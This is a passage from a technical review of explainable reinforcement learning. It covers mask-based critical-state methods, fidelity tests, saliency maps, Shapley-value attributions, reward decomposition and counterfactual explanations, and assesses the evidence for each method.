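Under this assumption, masking can't raise the return, so keeping the return the same amounts to keeping it as high as possible. The researchers therefore drop the upper limit and the multiplier λ. They run the masked agent, record the results and train the mask network with ordinary PPO on a modified reward:

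R′ = R + α · m

where m is 1 if the network masks the step and 0 otherwise. They read off the importance score as in StateMask. In eight tasks, training took 16.8% less time on average than StateMask, and the explanations were about as accurate.

The bonus α acts as a threshold. If we ignore the effects on later masking decisions, masking a state is worthwhile when a random action there lowers the expected return by less than α. With α at 1, the network would learn to mask the robot's corridor, where a random move lowers the expected return by 0.2, but not the ledge (6.3) or the fork (7.5). Jacq and colleagues' lazy agents instead receive a penalty for choosing an action themselves.

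A perfectly trained mask network would give both the ledge and the fork an importance of 1, because masking either would lower its reward. The finer differences between scores exist only because training stops before the network reaches this optimum. Even so, in its theoretical analysis, *RICE* treats the score as proportional to the advantage of the agent's action over a random one.

The assumption about random actions fails where the agent keeps making the same mistake, such as choosing a wrong door at the fork. The mask network would then learn to mask the fork and rate it as unimportant. True criticality has the same weakness. StateMask's objective gives some protection because it also counts an increase in return as an error.

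Cheng and colleagues (2023) had already compared the two approaches on four poorly trained agents. They trained one set of mask networks with StateMask and another simply to maximise the masked agent's return, with a term that encouraged masking. In Breakthrough, a board game, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 28.6% with direct maximisation and by 12.9% with StateMask. Direct maximisation also gave less accurate explanations for these agents. The researchers suggest that its networks masked the steps at which the agents lost their games, because random actions there gave them a chance of winning. The assumption behind direct maximisation was probably close enough to true for the agents in *RICE*, but it is risky for an agent whose failures an engineer wants to explain.

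### The fidelity test

To check whether an explanation has found the decisive steps, Guo and colleagues introduced a test that StateMask and RICE also use, with small changes:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode by importance and keep the top K, for example the top 10%.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch among them, and call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this stretch.
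4. Take random actions for the next l steps.
5. Let the agent follow its policy to the end, and measure the absolute change in return, d.

In the form used by Cheng and colleagues (2023), where higher is better, the fidelity score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change in return and L is the length of the episode. If random actions in 5% of an episode cause half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If they cause the full change but the stretch covers 20% of the episode, the score is only 1.6. *RICE* replaces the longest stretch with the window of steps that has the highest average importance.

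StateMask had the highest score in all ten games, whether K was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 episodes and repeated the experiment three times. They think EDGE did worse in the more complex games because its model can't handle long episodes.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because StateMask learns where random actions leave the return unchanged, and the test measures how much random actions change the return. The test fairly checks whether the network learned its task, but it favours StateMask over methods that define importance differently. A method designed to find states where one particular action is disastrous, such as the ledge, could find them reliably and still get a low score.

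Some of the baselines were also weak. One, Value-max, scores each state by its value V(s), which is the same in the robot's corridor, at the ledge and at the fork. Cheng and colleagues attribute this baseline to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both papers score states by differences between Q-values. A second baseline, the lazy gap, uses these differences, but several of the agents had no Q-values, so the researchers had to approximate them. EDGE used the same weights for all episodes, while StateMask scored each state separately.

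The fidelity score also penalises false alarms more than misses. Suppose a trip of 100 steps has two decisive moments, and a random action at either one causes the largest possible change in return. An explanation that marks only one of them scores log(1 / 0.01), or 4.6. If it also marks the four harmless steps next to that moment, the stretch grows to five steps and the score falls to 3.0. Missing the other decisive moment does not affect the score, because the test covers only one stretch. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches. Misses would usually be the more serious error for an engineer looking for dangerous states.

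Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 41 people, of whom 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning and 20% had never heard of it. They watched videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out in which each of four methods had highlighted the critical steps, and chose the method that best matched their intuition. StateMask was chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The survey covered only one game and used a convenience sample. It also measured agreement with intuition, which could favour an explanation that looks plausible over one that reveals an unexpected mistake. The survey did not ask participants to predict what the agent would do or to find a fault in its policy.

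### Retraining from critical states

If an explanation has found the steps that decide an episode, extra practice at those steps should help the agent. Guo and colleagues tested this by returning to the critical steps of lost episodes and trying random actions, up to ten times per episode. When actions led to a win, they stored them in a table, which the agent consulted whenever it reached a similar state. This raised the agent's win rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games.

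StateMask instead returned the agent to the start of the critical stretch and continued its training from there. This raised the win rates of well-trained agents by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in six games with winners and losers. Poorly trained agents gained much more, from 10 points in the penalty shoot-out to 69 in Breakthrough. But in Breakthrough, starting from states chosen by the three other methods also raised the win rate by 66 to 69 points, so most of the improvement there probably came from the extra training itself. The choice of states mattered more in Pong, where the gain was 13.6 points with StateMask and 5.8 with EDGE.

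Training only from critical states can also make an agent worse. In a computer-security task, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that an agent trained this way succeeded 50.8% of the time when it started from a critical state but only 36.2% of the time from the normal start, hardly better than the 33.8% before training. It had become good at situations it rarely reached on its own.

RICE therefore mixes the starting points. With a probability p, usually 0.25 or 0.5, it runs the agent for an episode, uses the mask network to find the most critical state and starts training from there. Otherwise, training begins from the normal start. The agent also receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RICE measures unfamiliarity by training one network to predict the output of another, fixed network, because the prediction error is large for states the agent has rarely seen. In the security task,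 mixing the starting points raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the bonus raised it to 68.2%.

The researchers also ran RICE with randomly chosen states instead of critical ones, which shows how much the explanation contributes. These are the average final rewards in four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Before retraining | Ordinary further training | Only from critical states | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
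|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

In driving and network defence, training only from critical states left the agent worse than before, and training from random states did less well than ordinary further training. RICE with critical states did best in all eight tasks. This result is better evidence than the fidelity test that the mask network finds useful states, because the agent's final reward does not depend on how the researchers define importance. For Hopper, though, critical states did only 0.4% better than random ones, which is within the variation between runs.

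Liu and colleagues used the Deep State Identifier to speed up learning in the Atari game Seaquest. A DQN agent normally updates its Q-values by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. With the detector, it looked ahead to the most critical state within the next five steps. Its average return was 4,147, compared with 1,987 for an agent that always looked five steps ahead. However, an agent using the best fixed number of steps the researchers found reached 3,937 without any critical states, and the difference between 3,937 and 4,147 is smaller than the variation between runs.

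Retraining from critical states fails if the agent has seen too little of its environment. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found this in Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Their agent had hardly left its starting point, so the mask network could not identify any useful states to retrain from, and RICE did no better than the bonus for unfamiliar states alone.

The importance scores also helped the researchers find a programming error. The agent in the security task often repeated an action and got a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first repetition as important. The researchers discovered that the reward function compared each new state with the start of the episode instead of the previous step, so the agent collected rewards for actions that achieved nothing. After they corrected this and tripled the rewards for intermediate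 steps, a newly trained agent succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%.

### Masks for several agents

StateMask can explain agents that act together, but only one at a time. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, gave each agent its own mask network and trained the networks together with the policies, so the method can't explain a finished agent. An agent follows its policy if its mask network's output is above a threshold τ and acts randomly otherwise. The agents regularly share the critical states they have found, so that the others can explore elsewhere. The main loss for the mask network is

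(average mask output − τ)²

with τ set to 0.5. Any network with an average output of 0.5 minimises this loss, whichever states it masks. The link to the return has to come from the additional terms for preserving the reward and for fidelity, which the paper describes only briefly.

In Pong, random actions at the critical steps identified by MAGIC-MASK lowered the reward by 15.1%, compared with 12.4% for StateMask. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means a better explanation, but then credit their method, MAGIC-MASK, with the smallest drop, although it had the largest. The agents were also trained in different ways, so the difference may come from the agents and not the explanations. StateMask's values on two other metrics are identical across Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving simulator, which would be surprising for independent measurements in such different tasks. The experiments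 used teams of up to four agents and did not include a user study.

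## Explaining one action by the inputs that influenced it

Once an engineer has found the step that decided a failed delivery, they need to know why the robot acted as it did there. It may have turned left at the fork because of a sign on the right-hand door, a shadow on the floor or its low battery. Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its influence on the action. If the input is an image, the scores form a saliency map, which people usually view as coloured patches over the image.

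Most of these methods score an input by estimating what the agent would have done without it. They define "without" differently, which affects the scores.

### Blurring one patch at a time

The quickest way to make a saliency map is to calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such gradient-based maps hard to interpret, partly because the tiny changes often correspond to nothing that could appear in the game. They blur part of the picture instead:

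1. Blur a small round patch of the current frame and leave the rest as it is.
2. Run the network on the altered frame.
3. Score the patch by how much the output changed.
4. Repeat with patches all over the frame.

There are two scores, one for the policy and one for the value estimate:

S_policy = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The original frame is I and the blurred one is I′. The list u contains the network's raw score for each action, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With an 80 × 80 image and a patch every five pixels, one map takes 256 extra passes through the network. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, whereas covering it with a grey square would add edges that the network might react to.

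To test the method on agents whose reasons they knew, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games and trained agents to imitate an expert. For some agents the hints showed the expert's most likely action, and for others they were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed. Of 31 students who watched two such agents play Breakout, 35.5% identified the more robust one from ordinary videos, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps. All of them saw the ordinary videos first, so a second viewing may have helped a little.

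The maps also helped the researchers find a likely cause of poor play in Ms. Pac-Man. The ghosts barely showed up in the maps, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught it.

### Keeping only the effects on the chosen action

A blurred patch can get a high score even if it has little to do with the action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which a bishop traps two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but older methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse. The paper's method, SARFA, highlights inputs whose removal makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others (specificity) without changing how the other actions compare among themselves (relevance).

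For specificity, SARFA converts the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax and measures how far the probability of the chosen action â falls when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest, and measures how much their probabilities change. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes. The two parts are then combined in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

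K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this invented example, the delivery robot turns left toward a lift. The last column shows how much the Q-value of the chosen action falls, a simpler score that Puri and colleagues attribute to Iyer and colleagues.

| Input removed | Q-values: left, right, straight | Δp | K | SARFA score | Fall in Q-value of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | – | – | – | – |
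| Battery reading | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lift doors on the left | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| "Locked" sign on the right | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

SARFA correctly ignores the battery, which affects all three moves equally. Its treatment of the sign is more debatable. The sign gets a reduced score because removing it makes turning right look better, but that effect is why the robot didn't turn right. The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. At the fork, where the Q-values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, if removing an input lowered the best one to 8, the probabilities would barely change and the input's SARFA score would be about 0.002.

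Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players puzzles with or without a saliency map of the solution:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. The study shows that SARFA's maps are good hints for finding a strong move. It did not test whether the maps help people understand a program that plays badly, which is usually when an engineer wants an explanation.

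### Shapley values: sharing the credit

Removing one input at a time fails when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a car can use either the arrow on a road sign or the distance shown below it to work out that it should turn right. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the car's decision, so both would get a score of 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. The Shapley value of an input is the average change when it becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Suppose the probability that the robot turns left is 0.25 if it knows nothing, 0.75 if it knows only the sign, 0.35 if it knows only its battery level, and 0.95 if it knows both. (These numbers are invented.) Then

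sign: ½ [(0.75 − 0.25) + (0.95 − 0.35)] = 0.55

battery: ½ [(0.35 − 0.25) + (0.95 − 0.75)] = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.70, the whole difference between knowing nothing and knowing everything. For a set F of n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every set C of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(C) is the result when only the inputs in C are known. Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing the credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, inputs that never contribute get nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the separate shares. For the car that can use either the arrow or the distance, each gets 0.25.

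### SVERL: the action, the prediction and the result

The Shapley formula can divide any result v among the inputs, so researchers have to choose v. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that earlier researchers had often chosen the agent's value function, which explains a prediction rather than the agent's behaviour. Their framework, SVERL, separately measures how much each input contributes to the probability of the action, to the predicted return, and to the return the agent actually gets. It measures the last of these by hiding some inputs from the agent in the state being explained and letting it follow its normal policy in all other states.

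*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car that passes two junctions. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip.

| What the inputs share | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
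|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return. Someone asking why the car turned right would want the first row, while an engineer deciding which signs to keep clean would want the second. The predictions can be misleading for either purpose. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every input contributes 0 to the predicted return, even when the agent must block a winning line. The contributions to the expected return correctly identify the opponent's two marks.

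SVERL hides an input by averaging over the states the agent visits in which the known inputs have the same values:

π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′ | known inputs) π(a|s′)

This avoids giving the network impossible situations, but it can credit an input that the network ignores. The car meets only two signs, each with its own arrow and distance. If its network used only the arrow, SVERL would still give the distance 0.25, because the distance is enough to predict the turn. The popular software package SHAP instead fills in the hidden inputs independently. An ignored input then gets 0, but the network may receive an arrow and a distance that never occur together. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own approach because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Independent filling is clearly better for finding out which inputs the network relies on whenever the resulting combinations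 are realistic.

Averaging these values over an agent's experience does not produce a global explanation. Beechey and colleagues proved in 2025 that an input's average contribution to the probability of any given action, over the states the agent visits, is always zero. The contributions cancel out because they measure differences from the average. Contributions to the expected return don't have to average to zero, but the researchers are unsure what their average would mean.

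Even experts can misread Shapley values. The 2023 paper explained why a taxi's horizontal position contributed less to its performance than its vertical position, but the 2025 paper reports that the two values had accidentally been swapped. The researchers had found a plausible reason for the wrong numbers by looking at only some combinations of inputs. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that any explanation based on them needs a separate test.

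### Approximating Shapley values

The number of combinations doubles with every input. The 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board have 65,536 combinations, and 36 inputs have about 69 billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate the values. To explain actions, one network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when a random selection of inputs is hidden. Another learns to output a Shapley value for each input, by minimising

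[π_C − π_∅ − Σ φᵢ]²

over many states, actions and sets C, where the sum covers the inputs in C and π_∅ is the action's probability when no input is known. A final correction makes the values add up exactly. After training, the network explains a new state in a single pass.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged reliably in a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, taking about as many updates as with 24 inputs, but nobody can compute the true values for a game that large. The second network's training error measures only how closely it matches the first network, whose errors it would reproduce. A variant that replaces the first network with randomly drawn states halved the training time in the small game and was more accurate. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested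 whether the explanations help people.

### Learning which pixels to keep

A collection of individually important patches may not be enough to make the agent act as it did. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a network called VisionMask to find pixels that are. Unlike StateMask, which replaces actions at certain time steps, VisionMask hides parts of the picture. It produces one map for every available action, and its training minimises

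L = L_action + λ₁ L_rest + λ₂ L_area

The first term rewards a map if the agent still takes the chosen action when all pixels outside the highlighted area are replaced with background. It also penalises maps for other actions if they lead the agent to take the chosen one. L_rest favours maps that make the agent's choice closer to random when it receives only the pixels that were not highlighted, and L_area keeps the highlighted area small. Training the mask network doesn't change the agent, but it requires access to the agent's network, and each agent needs its own mask network.

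Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask in six environments, including Super Mario Bros., a driving simulator and a 3D shooting game. Agents that saw only the highlighted pixels took their original action in 88% to nearly 100% of test states. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 96%, compared with 17% for both SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In the driving simulator, SARFA scored almost as high as VisionMask (97.6% against 98.1%). As with StateMask, the test closely resembles the training objective, which is to find pixels that lead the agent to take its original action. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent relied on those pixels when it saw the full picture.

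Removing whole objects is a more independent test. When the researchers removed a carnivorous plant that VisionMask had highlighted, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent stopped firing after they removed a highlighted shark. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the test would succeed. In a survey of 63 people, more than 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful, but the survey recorded only their own opinion of how well they understood the agent.

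### The case against reading reasons into saliency maps

When people see that certain pixels affected an agent's output, they usually go on to say that the agent is aiming, tracking an enemy or preparing for a race. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers had tested such statements. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for what the agent did, and only three came with further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

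Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim based on a saliency map in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, which means that the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the object and see whether the rest of the claim still holds. Blurring pixels isn't enough, because it can produce an image that could never occur in the game. They instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the positions of objects and other details. They trained agents on two games and tested three claims with gradient-based maps, blur-based maps and maps made by hiding whole objects.

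In Breakout, the player destroys a wall of bricks with a ball, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The tunnel is highly salient, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when it moves. Researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended partly on where the tunnel was.

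In the game Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to decide where to go next. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For saliency maps made by hiding objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, which supports the paper's main conclusion that the map gives little indication of how the agent will behave when the score changes.

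If an agent playing Amidar had learned to avoid enemies, they should become more salient as they approach. In blur-based saliency maps from 1,000 recorded frames, closer enemies were slightly more salient, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction, so something else that varied during the game had probably produced the pattern in the recording.

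Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it on their own. Their experiments covered one type of agent in two games, and they measured saliency and reward, not whether the agent chose a different action. The results are therefore stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. In Breakout, an agent that had learned separate habits for the left and right sides would produce such an uneven map. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, since changing the score lowered the rewards.

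### Sanity checks and later tests

A map should also depend on what the agent has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones and makes the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original cannot be showing anything the network learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied this test to game-playing agents. Blur-based maps depended much more on the learned parameters when they measured only the effect on the chosen action, which supports the idea behind SARFA.

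*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used, so passing is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Two gradient-based methods passed on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. A map that passes may still mislead someone about why the agent acted.

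*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared saliency maps with measured performance by placing an unfamiliar object in front of simulated robots. The object was highly salient for one robot and barely salient for another, but both lost more than 70% of their performance. An engineer who relied on the maps would have thought the second robot was safe. SVERL addresses this problem by measuring how much inputs contribute to the expected return, although it still measures the effect of hiding inputs, not of adding a new object.

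These criticisms still apply. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as still mainly an exploratory tool in this field, and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how their patterns change during training. Saulières also reports a call for research into which ways of altering the input suit which tasks.

### How to check a saliency map

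An engineer with a simulator can test the explanation a saliency map suggests. For example, if the sign on the right-hand door is the most salient part of the picture when the robot turns left, the engineer can test whether the sign influenced the turn.

1. **State the claim and a prediction.** The claim might be that the robot turned left because the sign marks the right-hand door as locked. It predicts that the robot will turn right more often without the sign, and that it will avoid the left-hand door if the sign hangs there instead. "The robot is looking at the sign" predicts nothing.
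2. **Change the object in the simulator.** Remove or move the sign itself, so that the camera image stays realistic, and leave everything else as it was.
3. **Record the action.** Compare the action probabilities before and after, since a large change may not be enough to reverse the decision. If the question is about performance, let the episode continue and compare the returns too.
4. **Change something the map did not highlight.** If removing a poster of the same size has the same effect, the robot may be reacting to any change in the picture.
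5. **Repeat in many states.** Include forks with different lighting, distances and layouts, and decide in advance what counts as a success. If the robot changes its action as predicted at 41 of 50 forks without the sign and at 3 of 50 without the poster, the claim has good support. (These numbers are invented.) The nine failures may show where it does not apply.

If removing the sign has no effect, the robot might still have used it, because another input may provide the same information. For instance, a red light above the door could also mean "locked", so the engineer should remove both. If the robot has a memory, it may remember a sign it saw several steps earlier, so the engineer has to remove the sign before the robot first sees it and run the episode from there.

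## Explaining one action by comparing it with alternatives

Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long way round usually has another route in mind. A saliency map might highlight the staircase on the short route, but it doesn't show what the robot expected to lose by going that way, or what would have to change for it to take that route. To answer this, researchers compare the rewards the agent expects from each action, simulate what follows the action it rejected, or look for a similar situation in which it would act differently. Some also explain an action by the chain of causes and effects linking it to a reward.

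### Splitting the reward into types

If the robot's Q-value is 2.5 for a safe route and 1 for a fast one, it prefers the safe route, but the two numbers give no reason. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train agents to learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The total reward is the sum of the types, so the Q-values add up in the same way:

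Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where the sum covers every type of reward c. These are invented Q-values for the two routes:

| Type of reward | Safe route | Fast route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Time | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Falls | −0.5 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Collisions with people | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| Battery use | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

The differences explain the choice, but a long list of them is hard to take in, and some tasks have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages:

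1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Time and battery use come to 4.
2. Collect its advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed this total. Fewer falls (2.5) are not enough, but fewer falls and fewer collisions together come to 4.5.
3. Leave out the smallest advantage in this set. That leaves 2.5.
4. Collect the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed what is left. Time alone is enough, at 3.

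The explanation is that the robot expects fewer falls and collisions on the safe route, and that these advantages outweigh the extra time. The last two steps show that the explanation needs both advantages, because fewer falls alone would not make up for the extra time. It leaves out delivery and battery use.

### Training the separate Q-values

Separate Q-values can be inconsistent if the agent learns them independently. An earlier method, HRA, updates each one as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. It would calculate the robot's Q-value for time as if the robot took the fast route from the next junction onward, and its Q-value for falls as if it took the safe route. The robot can't take both routes on one trip, so the sum of these Q-values would not correspond to any possible trip.

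Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in the next state, and use it to update every type:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

They proved that this rule leads to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested a network version in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the correct values. Its average error fell almost to zero. HRA's error stayed large, and its agent stood right below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The agent's separate Q-values showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it would end the episode, and it expected to collect both the gold and the treasure if it did anything else.

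In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. To speed up learning, designers had added small bonuses for flying slowly and approaching the landing pad. The method showed that these bonuses determined almost every decision, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. The researchers also found that HRA predicted large positive returns for rewards that could only be negative, and traced this to an error that the training algorithm had amplified. A single Q-value per action would probably have hidden both problems.

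*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extended the approach from Q-learning to many actor-critic algorithms. A finished agent usually has no separate Q-values for each type of reward, but an engineer with a simulator could replay each action and add up each type separately. This would show what actually follows each action rather than what the agent expected.

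Some rewards do not split into meaningful parts. At the fork, the robot either completes the delivery or doesn't, so decomposing the reward would give no more information than the Q-values, which are 10 for one door and 0 for the others. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a method that learns to split a reward into parts so that pursuing one part doesn't earn the others. Someone would still have to work out what each learned part means before using it in an explanation.

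Splitting Q-values correctly doesn't fix errors in them, either. The explanation for the robot that learned only from recordings without falls would correctly show that falls played no part in its decision, but an operator could easily conclude from this that the fast route was safe.

### Playing out the rejected action

People may find it easier to judge a choice by watching its consequences. COViz, a method that Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) introduced in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The program forces this action, lets the agent follow its policy for a few more steps, and shows a recording of the result together with one that starts with the preferred action. Like the replays that measure criticality, this requires a simulator that can return to a saved state.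 It also requires the agent's ranking of its actions. To pick the states worth showing, Amitai and colleagues compare the values of the states at the end of the two recordings:

importance(s) = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|

The formula relies on the agent's own value estimates and leaves out any rewards it collects along the way.

The two recordings are often almost the same. Amitai and colleagues first tried selecting states by the differences between their Q-values, but the agents in their driving simulator usually returned to their original path after the forced action. One wrong step in the robot's corridor would be just as uninformative, since the robot would step back. The researchers suggest forcing several actions in a row.

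The choice of alternative matters too. At the ledge, the robot's second-best move is harmless, so COViz would show two safe trips that take almost the same time. A person who wonders why the robot didn't go straight ahead needs to see it fall down the stairs. COViz can also play out the worst action or one the user picks, but the researchers did not test these options.

They did test whether COViz helps people work out what an agent values. Three driving agents received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each agent, participants watched four scenes and judged which of two rewards it cared about more. In one study, 115 people each saw a single kind of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw three kinds. These are the shares of correct answers:

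| Explanation | Study with 115 people | Study with 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The paper describes each method alone as better than guessing, but its sample question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. If the other questions also had two answers, only the combination of methods did better than chance. The agents' networks followed HRA's design. If they also used HRA's update rule, the charts of separate Q-values may have been inaccurate, which could have lowered the scores for reward decomposition.

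### Changing the picture until the action changes

COViz compares different actions in the same state, while other methods change the state until the agent chooses a different action. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the original but leads the agent to take another action. In its Space Invaders example, the agent moves right in the original picture and shoots in the altered one.

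Similar explanations are common for programs that make one-off decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. They tell a rejected applicant what to change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues that this kind of explanation can't simply carry over to agents, because their actions also depend on goals and plans. A different destination might make the robot turn right, and no change to the picture of the fork would reveal that.

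To generate altered pictures, Olson and colleagues train two networks. The first produces a description of a picture that leaves out information about the agent's action. The second rebuilds the picture from this description and the agent's action probabilities, so giving it different probabilities produces a different picture. The method needs extensive access to the internals of the agent's network, and the training does not directly ensure that the agent would take the intended action in the new picture.

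Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, need only pictures labelled with the agent's actions. They sort the pictures by action and train a network to translate them from one group to another, much as an image program might turn horses into zebras. The training rewards the network if

- the new picture looks like a real one from the game,
- a second network, which has learned to predict the agent's actions, assigns the intended action to it, and
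- translating the picture back restores the original.

The last condition discourages unnecessary changes. When Huber and colleagues gave the new pictures to five agents in Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the agents took the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. Even the better method often fails, but an engineer can discard the failures by running the agent on each picture before showing it to anyone. This check is imperfect in Atari games because the agents normally receive the last four frames, while Huber and colleagues generate only one frame and repeat it four times. Nothing in the scene moves, and this alone might change some actions.

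Counterfactual states can help people notice what an agent ignores. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues asked people which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. One agent could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. According to Huber and colleagues, the explanations helped people identify the flawed agent, but the task was fairly easy because the cannon never changed in that agent's counterfactual states.

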